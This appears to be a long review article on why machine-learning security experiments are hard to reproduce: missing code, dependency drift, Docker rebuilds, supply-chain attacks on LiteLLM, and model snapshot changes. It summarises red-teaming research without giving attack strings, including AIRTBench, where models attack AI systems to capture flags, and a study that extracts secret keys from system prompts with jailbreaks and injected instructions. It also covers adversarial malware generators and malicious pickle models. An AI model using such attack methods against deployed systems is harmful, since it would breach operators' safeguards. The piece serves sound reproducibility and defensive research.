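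These totals do not match the paper's own table, which lists 37 works, 12 of them without public code. The table lists irreparable code problems for only two defences. Others failed because files were missing, the documentation was too thin, or the method did poorly on CIFAR-10. One privacy library, for example, reached only about 35% accuracy with the type of network Landseer uses. The "six" therefore probably includes more than software bugs. By either count, missing code eliminated more defences than old dependencies did. Other researchers have examined a much larger set of papers to measure how often machine-learning security code still runs.

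The team counted a result as reproduced if it was within 3% of the published one. They chose this tolerance to allow for ordinary variation between runs, which can come from GPU calculations, different hardware, small library changes or undocumented data preparation. They do not say whether 3% means percentage points or a share of the published figure. For a published accuracy of 50%, the accepted range would be 47–53% in the first case and 48.5–51.5% in the second.

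The team allowed itself to update outdated packages, Python versions and function calls, as long as the method stayed the same. After these repairs, it repeated the original experiments and checked that the new results were within 3% of the original ones. This tests a repair much better than checking that the program starts.

Not all of the 14 met that standard. In Landseer, a defence also counts as replicable if it gives consistent results with different data or modified code. For instance, the team could not reproduce differential privacy with the ResNet-18 network but got it to work with ResNet-20.

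The tolerance may also make Landseer's findings on combinations less certain. The team classes a change of 2% to 5% in a score as moderate interference and anything larger as severe. If ordinary runs can differ by 3%, a drop of 2.5% may be chance, so the severe cases are more convincing. Repeating a combination with different random seeds, which Landseer can do, would help settle the matter, but the published interference tables give no error ranges.

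### A Docker image for every malware generator

Containers are also useful for isolating attack tools. An adversarial malware generator alters a malicious program until a classifier labels it harmless, while trying to keep the program working. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five such generators, which relied on different and often outdated versions of Python and its libraries. They ran each generator from its own Docker image, which also helped contain the live malware.

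One generator came with a container image that worked unchanged. Košťál and Jureček wrote Dockerfiles for the other four and adjusted their dependencies. One of these, MalwareTotal, also relied on a commercial Windows-only packer, a program that compresses or disguises executable files. The researchers replaced it with a free Linux packer and retrained the part of MalwareTotal that chooses the alterations. The container therefore ran a somewhat different attack from the published one, and they warn that the generators' results may differ from those under optimal settings.

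In one configuration, MalwareTotal attacked a newer classifier, EMBER2024, which ran in a separate container. The generator requested scores from it over HTTP. Unlike Landseer's directories, this connection lets an attack use each score to choose its next step, even when the attack and the target need incompatible packages.

The containers could not prevent errors in the generators themselves. During final checks, Košťál and Jureček found that one generator, Pesidious, had returned the same file for different inputs 332 times in one of their two datasets and 2,143 times in the other. It had also returned 59 files unchanged in the first dataset and 443 in the second. A simple count of undetected outputs would include an unchanged file as a success if the classifier had already missed it before the attack. Košťál and Jureček replaced the faulty files, but they had already used the data in an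 experiment on corrupted training sets. They expect the effect on that experiment to be small.

Some inputs produced no result. If a container logged nothing for ten minutes, the harness restarted it once. If it froze again, the harness discarded that batch.

### Models that a scanner could not run

Missing results are more serious when a test is meant to show that something is safe. Many developers download trained models from public sites such as Hugging Face. Some model files contain code, and a file in Python's pickle format can run commands as soon as a program loads it. A dynamic scanner loads the model in a controlled environment and monitors what the model does to the computer.

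Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, built a scanner that compares a model's actions with a list of expected actions. Reading the model file is normal, but connecting to a remote server while loading a local file is suspicious. The team collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face and analysed 77,974. The scanner flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious.

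The remaining 10,815 files, or 12.2%, all dropped out because they needed packages beyond the main machine-learning libraries in the test environment. If malicious files were equally common among them, they would include about three more. But the rate could be higher, since an attacker who knows how the scanner works could make a model depend on an unusual package.

Digregorio and colleagues excluded these files because a model that stops at a missing package may never run its malicious code. Ali and Case (2026) observed this problem in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. Their scanner, ModelShield, detected 47 of 84 files labelled malicious. Five of the 37 it missed needed packages that were not installed, including requests, a common web library. When Ali and Case installed the packages and ran the five files again, ModelShield detected all of them. This raised the detection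 rate from 56% to 62% with no change to the scanner or the model files.

A separate environment for every model would solve much of this problem, but Ali and Case considered it infeasible for the 145,000 models in their larger scan because it would have taken too much time and storage, and many models do not list their dependencies. They instead used five ready-made Python environments, which covered the frameworks of 99.8% of the models. A PyTorch model can still need a package that the PyTorch environment lacks, and they warn that malicious code that depends on a missing package may "fail silently".

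The environment can also cause false alarms. Digregorio and colleagues describe a harmless model that the scanner ModelTracer flagged for opening a network socket. A package that Python imported while loading the model had actually opened the socket. Their own scanner avoids this error by loading such packages before it starts monitoring the model.

The large scan by Digregorio and colleagues also checked models only during loading, so it could miss those that do damage only when a program uses them. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, 19 were of this kind. An accurate summary of the scan would list 23 malicious files, 77,951 with no suspicious action during loading, and 10,815 without a result. Reporting only "23 malicious files out of 88,789" would make the files without a result look clean.

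## Machine-learning security papers: how much of the code still runs

Missing code ruled out more defences from Landseer than old dependencies did, and a larger survey suggests that missing code is common. Olszewski and colleagues looked for the code behind 744 papers that four leading security conferences (USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS) published from 2013 to 2022. They checked the papers, the authors' websites and search engines, and found code for 298 papers, or 40%. For about 1% of the papers, the promised code never appeared or the linked repository was empty.

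Every paper in the survey trained and evaluated a machine-learning model, but some did so for ordinary security work, such as guessing passwords or checking cookie notices, so the figures cover more than attacks on AI systems. They are still a useful baseline because attacks on classifiers rely on the same frameworks and kind of research code.

### One hour of repair per artifact

Researchers call the code and data that accompany a paper its artifact. The team downloaded each artifact and followed its README, the instruction file that usually comes with code. If the code did not run, they spent up to one hour on setup and debugging before marking it as not working. If an artifact included training code but no trained model, they trained the model for ten hours, even where the original researchers recommended months. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published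 figure. When a second reviewer found a way around a failure, the team kept the better outcome. The study took about eight person-years.

| Outcome | Share of the 298 artifacts |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 56% |
| Ran and gave the claimed result | 20% |
| Ran but gave a different result | 4% |
| Ran, but with arguments, files or outputs missing | 18% |

The paper's counts for each conference add up to 302 artifacts instead of 298, and by those counts the last group is closer to 22%. They also show that 59 artifacts gave the claimed result, about 8% of all 744 papers.

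The last group shows why it isn't enough for code to run. One paper claimed that its system improved performance, but its experiment printed only "DONE!" and saved no files. Many other artifacts only analysed a small example or demonstrated a tool, so the team had no results to compare with those in the paper.

Only 28% of the artifacts worked without repair. Up to an hour of work per artifact raised the share that ran to between 42% and 44% (the paper gives both figures), and a second hour would probably have raised it further. The Landseer team, for example, got most of the defences with official code to work after repairs. The 56% that did not run are best read as artifacts that a capable outsider could not start quickly, since some would run after a week's work. The limit on training time may also explain some of the different results, because a model that needs a month of training can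 fall short after ten hours even if the code is correct.

### Missing versions and missing files

Olszewski and colleagues name packages and dependencies as the most common problem they encountered. Often an artifact did not specify a package version, and the current version no longer worked with the code. Some artifacts from as late as 2022 used TensorFlow 1, which pip could no longer install, so the team had to build it from source. Others depended on packages that nobody maintained any more.

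Many failures came from missing material rather than software versions. Some programs called functions from files that were not in the repository, or loaded trained models that the researchers had not released. Others came with raw data but no labels. One repository had a detailed README but no data, and collecting the data again required a $1,000 oscilloscope. 13% of the READMEs contained only a title. One artifact had more than 70 files and no instructions, and running its main file did nothing because all the code in it was commented out.

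Olszewski and colleagues do not report how many artifacts failed for each reason, so the 56% is not the rate of dependency failures. The causes also overlap. If a README doesn't list the required packages, the failure is both a gap in the instructions and a dependency problem. An artifact may have several faults, but the team sees only the one that stops the program first.

In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (2025), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues extended the work to 2,009 papers on all kinds of security from four other conferences. They found 579 artifacts and got 35% of them to run, again with about an hour of repair. Among the machine-learning artifacts, 39% ran. This time they counted separately the 11% they could not try because they lacked the hardware or a licence. Among Python artifacts, the most common obstacle was the lack of an explicit list of requirements. In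 one case the code relied on another developer's software, whose interface had changed since publication.

Even when code still runs, the online data it depends on can change. In the 2023 survey, the team needed less than ten minutes to reproduce a paper on cookie consent, because its repository included trained models and thorough instructions. *The Reproducibility Revolution*, an article from the Florida institute where Olszewski works, describes an award-winning study of cookie violations, possibly the same one. When researchers tried to reproduce that study, 14.9% of its web addresses no longer worked. A test that collects its data from live websites would therefore have a different sample, even with the same package versions.

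### Artifacts that had already passed a review

Many security conferences now have an artifact evaluation committee, a group of researchers who try out the code of accepted papers. The committee awards badges to artifacts that are available, work, or reproduce the paper's main results. A badge for reproduced results means someone outside the original team once got the code to work, so a later failure is more informative than a failure of untested code.

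Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tried 97 artifacts with results-reproduced badges from the PETS and ACSAC conferences, dating from 2020 and a more recent year. According to *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an article by Ballon from the researchers' institute, the team generally spent at most an hour on each artifact. They could search the web and ask AI systems for help, but they did not contact the original researchers.

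Twelve artifacts were missing or incomplete, 23 needed hardware or software that the team did not consider widely available, and 19 failed to run within the hour. The other 43 ran, which is 44% of all the artifacts and 69% of the 62 that were complete and suited the team's standard environment. Of those 43, 23 took less than ten minutes of active effort. The team did not check the scientific claims, so the 43 are comparable to the artifacts that ran in the 2023 survey, not to the smaller group that gave the claimed results.

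Three of the artifacts had worked during the conference's evaluation but were unusable four months later. These failures are better evidence of environment drift than most in these surveys, because the code had recently worked for somebody else. But a dead link or a deleted file could also have caused them, rather than a changed package.

Many of the artifacts were also complicated to set up. Mirkovic and colleagues report that 38% used more than one packaging method, such as a Docker image together with a Python environment, so a later user has to get each of them working.

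### Language-model studies and withdrawn models

Research that depends on a commercial language model is also vulnerable to the provider withdrawing the model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, reviewed 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI models, 18 seemed to have complete code and data. The team tried to repeat those 18 studies and found only five fit to run.

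They recorded the problems in each study, and many studies had several. Comparing those records with the list of five studies that ran shows which problems the team could overcome:

| Problem | Studies affected | Of these, studies that still ran |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete artifact | 6 | 0 |
| Dependency versions | 6 | 2 |
| Errors in the code | 5 | 1 |
| Withdrawn model | 5 | 2 |
| Incomplete documentation | 4 | 1 |
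| Code that could not be executed | 2 | 0 |
| Poor error handling | 2 | 1 |
| Withdrawn outside service | 1 | 0 |

All six studies with dependency problems also had at least one other problem. For one of them, the only other recorded problem was that the code could not be executed, which may have been a result of the dependencies. In the other three whose code never ran, the team also found missing files, errors in the code or a withdrawn model. Correct package versions alone might therefore have made the code run for one of the 18 studies. In another study, the team solved the dependency problem simply by installing older versions of the affected libraries.

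Some papers had tested several models, so if one had been withdrawn, the team could repeat the part of the study that used a model still available.

The team ran the five working studies up to 30 times each, with a limit of $500 per study. They calculated a range that covered 95% of the results and checked whether the published figures fell inside it. By this standard, none of the studies was fully reproducible, two were partly reproducible, and three were not reproducible.

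One of the three had used GPT-4 to translate programs between languages. The original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but in the repeated runs only 45.6% to 55.3% did. The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it had used, so Angermeir and colleagues chose one. They also had to build an environment for the five programming languages, using the versions the paper mentioned. Either change could have lowered the success rate, and the team would have needed the original model version or the original environment to tell which did.

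One of the partly reproducible studies asked GPT-3.5 to find security flaws in C and C++ code. About two-thirds of its published results fell within the new ranges, but some of those ranges were very wide. With one prompt, precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) varied from 50% to 82.35% between runs, although accuracy stayed between 50% and 54.15%. The published precision of 75.2% counts as reproduced, but almost any plausible figure would too, so the match is little evidence of whether the model or its environment has changed.

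### Coding agents and 2,226 machine-learning papers

In 2026 Hugging Face organised a much larger effort around ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Over 19 days, 1,221 participants used AI coding agents to check claims from 2,226 accepted papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. The agents fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was contradicted or disputed. Independent teams obtained conflicting results for 242 papers.

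These figures provide very little information about runtime environments, because the agents did not have to run the original software. Under the organisers' instructions, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, agents were to attempt an independent reproduction if a paper had no usable code. They could also replace a commercial model with a similar open one, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. If an old package would not install, an agent could write new code with current packages. Such a success supports the paper's claim, but the original program may still be broken.

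Where different teams checked the same paper and got conflicting results, the cause could be their software environments, but it could also be differences in their code, choice of model or scale of experiments. Some of the claimed contradictions turned out to be wrong on review. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing artifacts and small-scale tests, and gives no count of package or driver failures.

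The published records could still help somebody investigate these differences, because Hugging Face required agents to save their scripts, settings and logs. It also told them to leave virtual environments out of the published files, which saves a lot of space. But unless an agent saved a lock file or a list of installed versions, a later researcher can't tell which packages produced the result.

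### Whether artifact review helps

USENIX Security introduced its evaluation committee in 2020. Olszewski and colleagues tested whether the share of papers with code was higher from 2020 onwards than before. They shuffled the data between the two periods 10,000 times and found a difference larger than the observed one in 6.8% of the shuffles (p = 0.068), so they concluded that the change was not statistically significant.

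That result is weak evidence against committees. Of the four conferences, only USENIX Security had a committee in those years, and the test grouped papers by year instead of by conference, so most of the later papers came from conferences without one. A significant increase would also have been hard to interpret. Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, studied nearly 9,000 papers from the leading security conferences since 2000 and found that sharing rose steadily, but that recent changes in conference policy did not consistently coincide with an increase.

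Reviewed code seems to work more often. In the 2023 survey, USENIX Security artifacts that had gone to the committee were more likely to run than those that had not, but there were too few for a statistical test. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* had a large enough sample for one. At ACSAC, the share of artifacts that ran was 7 to 54 percentage points higher among those submitted to the committee (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, the interval extended from 18 points lower to 27 points higher, so the data do not show whether review made a difference.

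ACSAC's reviewers spent about a month exchanging messages with the researchers, who could fix problems and resubmit their code, while WiSec's reviewers tried the code and reported the outcome. The chance to make repairs may explain ACSAC's better result. So may self-selection, since review was voluntary and researchers who knew their code was fragile had a reason not to submit it.

A badge also does not guarantee that the code will work for later users. Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 artifacts that the USENIX committee had reviewed in 2022, and agreed with the badges given to 15. Most of the disagreements arose because only the committee had access to the data or because of package problems, such as code that imported a package missing from the installation list. Angermeir and colleagues found that eight of the 16 papers with a "reusable" badge did not meet its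 requirements a year later. Four artifacts were incomplete, three did not function and one lacked adequate documentation. Most of the artifacts had not changed since the conferences, so the incomplete ones were probably already incomplete when the reviewers awarded the badges, but the three that did not function may have worked at the time.

Conferences have since tightened their rules, mainly on availability. For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX accepted papers only on condition that the researchers shared their artifacts or explained why they could not. Checks that the code runs and reproduces the results remained optional, according to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*. Evidence from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, suggests that availability alone achieves little. For *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen,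 Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 100 papers. Of these, 87 had code, but the agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only eight.

IEEE S&P had no committee during the 2023 survey but now has one, which also considers the runtime environment. IEEE S&P's *Evaluation* requires reviewers to test code on public research computers whenever possible. A later researcher can then start on the same platform, although packages and outside services may have changed.

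*Living Artifacts* (Mirkovic and Balenson, 2026) proposes letting other researchers keep updating an artifact after publication. The published version would stay in storage, while newer versions would be adapted to changes in the surrounding software. This would help a tester who wants to use an old attack against a new model. To repeat the original measurement, the tester would still need the stored version and an environment in which it runs.

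Olszewski and colleagues recommend a list of exact package versions and a self-contained environment such as a Docker image. Artifacts that worked immediately in their survey often came with an image, a virtual machine or a setup script. But in later work, they found several repositories whose Docker images no longer built and whose code also failed when they ran it without Docker.

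## Rebuilding container images: what Docker preserves and what changes

To return to an old container, a tester can run the stored image again or rebuild it from its Dockerfile. In a rebuild, Docker runs the Dockerfile's instructions again, so a line such as `pip install torch` may fetch a newer version than it did a year ago.

Researchers often treat sharing an image and sharing a Dockerfile as equivalent. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, reviewed 56 papers, books and guides that discuss Docker. In some they found claims that sharing either one guarantees the same environment, and in others warnings that a Dockerfile can produce a different environment each time. Few of the claims in Docker's favour rested on measurements, so the team rebuilt thousands of images to test them.

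### Three standards for a rebuild

The loosest standard is that the image still builds, which may be enough for someone who only wants a working copy of an old tool. A stricter standard, which Malka and colleagues call functional reproducibility, is that the rebuilt image contains the same software at the same versions. Anyone who repeats an AI security test needs to meet at least this standard. The strictest is bitwise reproducibility, which means the new image is bit-for-bit identical to the old one.

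Testers can check bitwise reproducibility by comparing image digests. Docker builds an image in layers, each of which records the files that one instruction added, changed or deleted. It computes a hash of every layer, lists the hashes in a short file called a manifest, and uses a hash of the manifest as the image's digest. A different date on a single file changes its layer's hash and therefore the digest. A mismatch means the images differ, but the tester still has to find out whether the difference matters.

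### Images from 2023, rebuilt less than two years later

Malka and colleagues used the logs of GitHub Actions, a service that runs build jobs for software projects, to find old images and the exact instructions that had produced them. From more than 500,000 logged runs, collected in October 2023, they selected 5,298 successful Docker builds. They excluded builds that required secret keys or followed earlier steps they could not repeat with confidence. They then rebuilt each selected image in a fresh virtual machine.

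Comparing versions also required the original images. The logs gave the locations of 3,620, but 2,079 had disappeared from the registries, the online stores for images. Of the 1,541 that remained, 1,116 (72%) could be rebuilt. The share was the same for the whole collection, so the surviving images were apparently no easier to rebuild than the others. A scanner could list the packages in both the old and new copies of 1,096 of the rebuilt images.

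| Standard | Images that met it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Builds successfully | 3,836 of 5,298 | 72% |
| Same packages, in any version | 573 of 1,096 | 52% |
| Same major versions | 406 of 1,096 | 37% |
| Same major and minor versions | 271 of 1,096 | 25% |
| Exactly the same versions | 70 of 1,096 | 6% |
| All files identical | 4 | 0.4% |
| Same image hash | 0 | 0% |

In a version number such as 2.7.1, the major version is 2 and the minor version is 7. The shares for package versions cover only images that could be rebuilt. If those images were typical, a Dockerfile from 2023 had roughly a one in twenty chance of still building and producing exactly the same package versions.

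Most of the version changes were small. In half of the rebuilt images, at least 22.6% of packages had a different version, but in half of them fewer than 3% had a different major or minor version. Missing base images, the ready-made images that Dockerfiles build on, caused only 43 of the build failures.

The team also tested whether common advice on writing Dockerfiles helps. They used hadolint, a program that checks Dockerfiles for bad practices, and added two rules of their own. The rules covered steps such as pinning package versions, deleting temporary files and starting from an official base image. Results differed somewhat between Dockerfiles that followed the rules and those that broke them, but the rules explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image rebuilt and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version. Following certain pinning rules was associated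 with slightly worse results on some measures.

This is weaker support for pinning than one might expect, but there are plausible reasons for it. The rules check only the instructions in the Dockerfile, so they miss indirect dependencies that nobody has pinned. Pinning can also make a build fail, because Linux distributions often remove the old version of a package from their servers when they publish a new one. For someone repeating a security test, a failed build is better than an unnoticed change of version.

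The team rebuilt 106 of 121 official Docker images from the same period, or 88%, compared with 72% for the main collection. The difference may be due to experts writing the Dockerfiles for official images, but these images may also be simpler than a typical application. Malka and colleagues still recommend pinning, but don't promise that it will make an image reproducible. They caution that their sample may not represent all Dockerfiles, and that the rates would probably have been higher if they had rebuilt the images sooner and will fall further with time.

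### Two builds of the same Dockerfile

Images can differ even when very little time has passed. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories where a Dockerfile had changed in 2024 and tried to build one Dockerfile from each. The build succeeded for 1,123 repositories, or 56.1%. This is lower than the 72% reported by Malka and colleagues, partly because they started with builds that had once succeeded. Solarin also counted repositories that failed to download and builds that ran out of time as failures.

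Solarin built each of the 1,123 Dockerfiles twice with the same version of Docker and compared the digests. Only 30 pairs (2.7%) matched. Solarin then changed the build settings so that Docker used the date of the project's latest saved change instead of the current time. Another 209 pairs (18.6%) matched, while 884 (78.7%) still differed.

Every pair of images that Solarin inspected after this change still differed in timestamps or other file metadata. Of these pairs, 43% also had different system logs, 37% had different caches or small databases, and 20% had different compiled files. Solarin also tried to rebuild the official image for the Go programming language from its published Dockerfile. Three of the five layers matched the version on Docker Hub, including the large one with the Go tools. The other two differed in size by nine bytes and two bytes, which Solarin attributes to timestamps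 and metadata.

These differences almost never affect a test. For example, Python saves a compiled copy of each module it loads and normally stores a timestamp in it. Copies that differ only in their timestamps contain the same instructions, so the harness sends the same prompts and the scorer applies the same rule. A new date in an installation log also has no effect unless a program reads the log.

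About 13% of the inspected pairs differed in files specific to the application, such as generated reports or downloaded models. These differences are worth checking because they could affect test results. For example, if a Dockerfile downloads the classifier that a test uses as its scorer, a new version could count different replies as successful attacks.

Matching digests from two builds on the same day also don't guarantee that a later build will match. Solarin prints a small Dockerfile that produced identical images after a few corrections, including pinning the base image and version 3.0.0 of Flask, a package for web applications. The Dockerfile does not pin the packages that Flask needs. Two builds in quick succession will normally install the same versions of those packages, but a build a year later may not.

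A package update can change a test without causing an error. In July 2026, LiteLLM found a problem in versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 of its package for connecting to model providers. When a program used Anthropic's models through one of Amazon's interfaces, the package moved all system messages to a separate field at the top level of the request. Customers still received correct replies but paid two to three times as much, because the provider could no longer reuse earlier computations. Version 1.91.2 fixed the problem.

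Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model obeys a forged system message halfway through a conversation. With version 1.91.0, the model would have received that message outside the conversation, as part of its standing instructions. The test would have run normally but measured a different attack. A patch release corrected this, so two images with the same major and minor versions can still send a model different requests.

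### The Dockerfile for AIRTBench

*AIRTBench*, a benchmark from the security company Dreadnode, measures how well language models can attack AI systems. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models 70 challenges, such as persuading a chatbot to reveal a secret or altering an image to fool a classifier. The model being tested writes Python code, the harness runs it in a container, and the model solves a challenge by submitting a hidden string called a flag. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the 70 challenges at least once.

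The paper includes the Dockerfile for the container. Shortened, it reads:

```
FROM jupyter/scipy-notebook
RUN pip install torch torchvision torchaudio ...
```

The dots stand for six more packages, including the machine-learning library xgboost and the image-processing library kornia. Neither the base image nor any of the nine packages has a version number. The main text of the paper names a different base image, `jupyter/datascience-notebook`, so a reader can't be sure which one the team used without checking the published code.

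When a Dockerfile gives no tag for its base image, Docker uses the tag `latest`, which the publisher can move to a newer image. A rebuild could therefore start with a different version of Python or NumPy, the standard numerical library. pip would then look for the newest release of each of the nine packages that supports that Python version. If one of them needed an older NumPy, pip would replace the copy in the base image, which might break another package there.

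Such changes could affect the benchmark because the models write code for these packages largely from memory. If a model calls a torch function that a later release has removed, it gets an error message and has to find another way, which uses up some of its 100 permitted steps. On a hard challenge, it might run out of steps before finding the flag. A newer package might also make a challenge easier.

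The effect would probably vary by type of challenge. In 28 of the 70, the model attacks a chatbot or similar application with text, and may need only a few lines of code to send web requests. Package versions are more likely to matter in the 12 challenges that require misleading a classifier with altered images, sounds or data.

To pin the versions, a tester first has to find out what the original image contained. If the image still exists, running `pip freeze` in it lists its Python packages. If the tester knows only the date of the experiment, recent versions of pip can ignore releases uploaded after that date. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends this option as protection against newly published malware, but it also helps reconstruct an old environment. The result is only approximate, since some releases may no longer be on PyPI.

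The tester then lists the nine packages with exact versions in a file, here called `requirements.in`. The versions below are examples, not the ones used for AIRTBench:

```
torch==2.7.0
torchvision==0.22.0
torchaudio==2.7.0
...
```

The command `pip-compile --generate-hashes requirements.in` turns this list into a lock file with hashes, `requirements.txt`. The tester should run it with the same Python version and on the same type of processor as the base image. The new Dockerfile is:

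```
FROM jupyter/scipy-notebook@sha256:<digest>
COPY requirements.txt /tmp/requirements.txt
RUN pip install --no-cache-dir --require-hashes -r /tmp/requirements.txt
```

The digest in the first line fixes the base image, including Python and the system libraries. The option `--require-hashes` makes pip reject any file whose hash is not in the lock file. Because the base image already contains many packages, the tester should run `pip check` in the finished container to see whether the new packages conflict with them.

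The hashes are necessary because a version number does not always identify a single file. Publishers can add files to an existing release, and PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old only in July 2026, according to a post quoted by Willison. PyPI does not consider the output of `pip freeze` a lock file because it records versions but no hashes.

With these changes, a rebuild should either contain the same package versions as before or fail because a file is no longer available. The rebuilt image probably won't be bit-for-bit identical to the original, since pip's compiled Python files may contain new timestamps. A tester who wants the exact original has to keep a copy of the finished image outside the public registry. More than half of the images that Malka and colleagues looked for had disappeared in less than two years.

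Other people can't easily verify what went into a saved image. Courtès (2026), in a mailing-list message titled *Paper on reproducible Docker images*, points out that nobody can confirm that a Docker image came from its supposed Dockerfile. Courtès, who develops the package manager Guix, recommends using it to create the image instead. Guix aims to make both the image and its contents reproducible, and can store a record of how to build them. Malka and colleagues also favour such tools and cite experiments that support them. For a test that already uses pip, however, moving every package to Guix could take far more work than adding a lock file.

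### Hardware, remote services and downloads

Even a perfectly preserved image contains only files. The host supplies the kernel, processor, memory, graphics card and GPU driver, and sets any limits on processor time or memory. The host can therefore have a driver or graphics card newer than the image's copy of torch, which may then fail to start or produce slightly different numbers.

An image also normally runs on only one type of processor. Malka and colleagues restricted their study to x86-64, the type found in most PCs and servers. A tester with an ARM laptop must either emulate an x86-64 processor, which is slow, or use a separate ARM image with differently compiled packages. Publishers often publish both images under one tag, so two testers who type the same image name can receive different files. A test report should give the processor type along with the digest.

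For AIRTBench, the most important parts of the test are outside the container. The 70 challenges run on Dreadnode's servers, and the language models run mostly on their providers' machines. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5-preview during the experiment, so Dawson and colleagues could run it only about five times per challenge on average instead of ten. They identified some models by a dated version, such as `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219`, but others only by a general name, such as `gpt-4o`, which a provider can reassign to a newer version. They also used the provider's default settings for most models, which can also change.

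Dreadnode's servers limit how many requests a model can send. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran into this limit in 38.1% of its attempts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 16.4%. Dawson and colleagues consider the limit a realistic part of the test, since real attackers face similar ones. But if Dreadnode relaxed it, some models might solve more challenges with the same container image.

The container also has internet access, so a model can install other packages or download files while it works. Two runs that start from the same image can therefore end with different software. Testers can record every downloaded file and its hash, which lets others see what each model used without changing the test conditions, as blocking downloads would. Some challenges can't run in a container. Dawson and colleagues dropped one because it required access to physical hardware.

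### Pinned packages and security updates

The usual objection to pinning is that it preserves known security flaws. An image with fixed versions does not receive corrections, so someone has to keep updating the version list, by hand or with a tool. Malka and colleagues found contradictory advice in the publications they reviewed. Some recommend identifying a base image by digest, while others prefer a tag that the publisher regularly moves to a corrected version.

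Automatic updates also carry risks, as two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 show. In the March attack, users downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times in the roughly two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version.

The official LiteLLM Docker image was safe in March, but not in October. On 21 October, according to LiteLLM, the project's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI and as a container image. Because that system had signed the release, checking the signature would not have protected users. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May.

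Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the Docker Hub tags `latest` and `main-stable` referred to the malicious image for several hours. A Dockerfile that used either tag for its base image could have included the malware in a new build that day. A Dockerfile that specified an earlier image by its digest would have received that image. Attackers also hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package on PyPI in November, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

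As a compromise, PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore releases less than about three days old, except for urgent security fixes. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages in March and October, since each was available on PyPI for less than three hours. It does not help against malware that goes unnoticed for longer than the three-day delay.

A tester can avoid much of the conflict between repeating old results and updating tools with known flaws by keeping two images. The tester freezes one and uses it only to compare new results with old ones. The tester keeps the other updated for current work, saving a new lock file and digest after each update to record the versions behind every result. Keeping both images takes more storage and some duplicate test runs.

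The frozen image still needs protection while it runs. The tester can give it a temporary API key with a low spending limit, keep other credentials out of the container, and allow connections only to the services that the test needs. This is harder for a benchmark like AIRTBench, where the container has open internet access and runs code written by a model looking for weaknesses. Running the container in a separate, disposable virtual machine would limit the damage if the model exploited an old flaw in the container.

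If a test measures whether an agent can break into an application through a vulnerable package, updating that package removes the weakness the agent is supposed to find. The tester then has to keep the vulnerable version in the target's image, but can still update the separate container that runs the harness.

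## Jailbreak tests repeated on other model versions and serving software

A stored container image keeps the test harness and its packages, but the target usually runs elsewhere. The target's name can stay the same while the model or the software around it changes. Commercial providers release several dated versions of a model, called snapshots, under one general name. Open models also circulate in quantized copies, which store the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) at lower precision to save memory.

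In *Chasing Shadows* (2026), Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured how much the choice of snapshot or quantized copy changes a model's resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks.

### One secret key and sixteen attacks

The team put a secret key in each model's system prompt and told the model to keep it confidential. An attack succeeded if the model's reply contained the key, so the scorer did not need to judge whether a reply was harmful. The 16 attack types included jailbreaks, injected instructions and adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking text that make a model more likely to comply. The team planned 1,000 attempts for each configuration and varied the wording of the system prompt.

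These are the success rates for OpenAI's snapshots, from oldest to newest:

| Model | First snapshot | Second snapshot | Third snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% | 16.11% | |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% | 8.05% | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% | 2.13% | 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo changed by a large amount. Attacks succeeded about three and a half times as often on the newer snapshot, which OpenAI released less than three months after the older one, and the gap is far too wide to be chance. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore have reported a success rate of either 5% or 16%. The differences for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are small enough to be chance, and GPT-4o's fall from 1.01% to 0.10% rests on about eleven successful attacks in total. All ten snapshots date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates don't show how vulnerable current models are.

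Different snapshots of a model can also classify the same text differently, which matters if a language model scores the tests. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study of hateful tweets that had identified its model only as GPT-4. Three versions from the GPT-4 family detected 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful tweets. The oldest version classified one insulting tweet about unvaccinated people as hateful, while the newest classified it as toxic but not hateful because it did not incite violence or hatred.

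### Quantized copies

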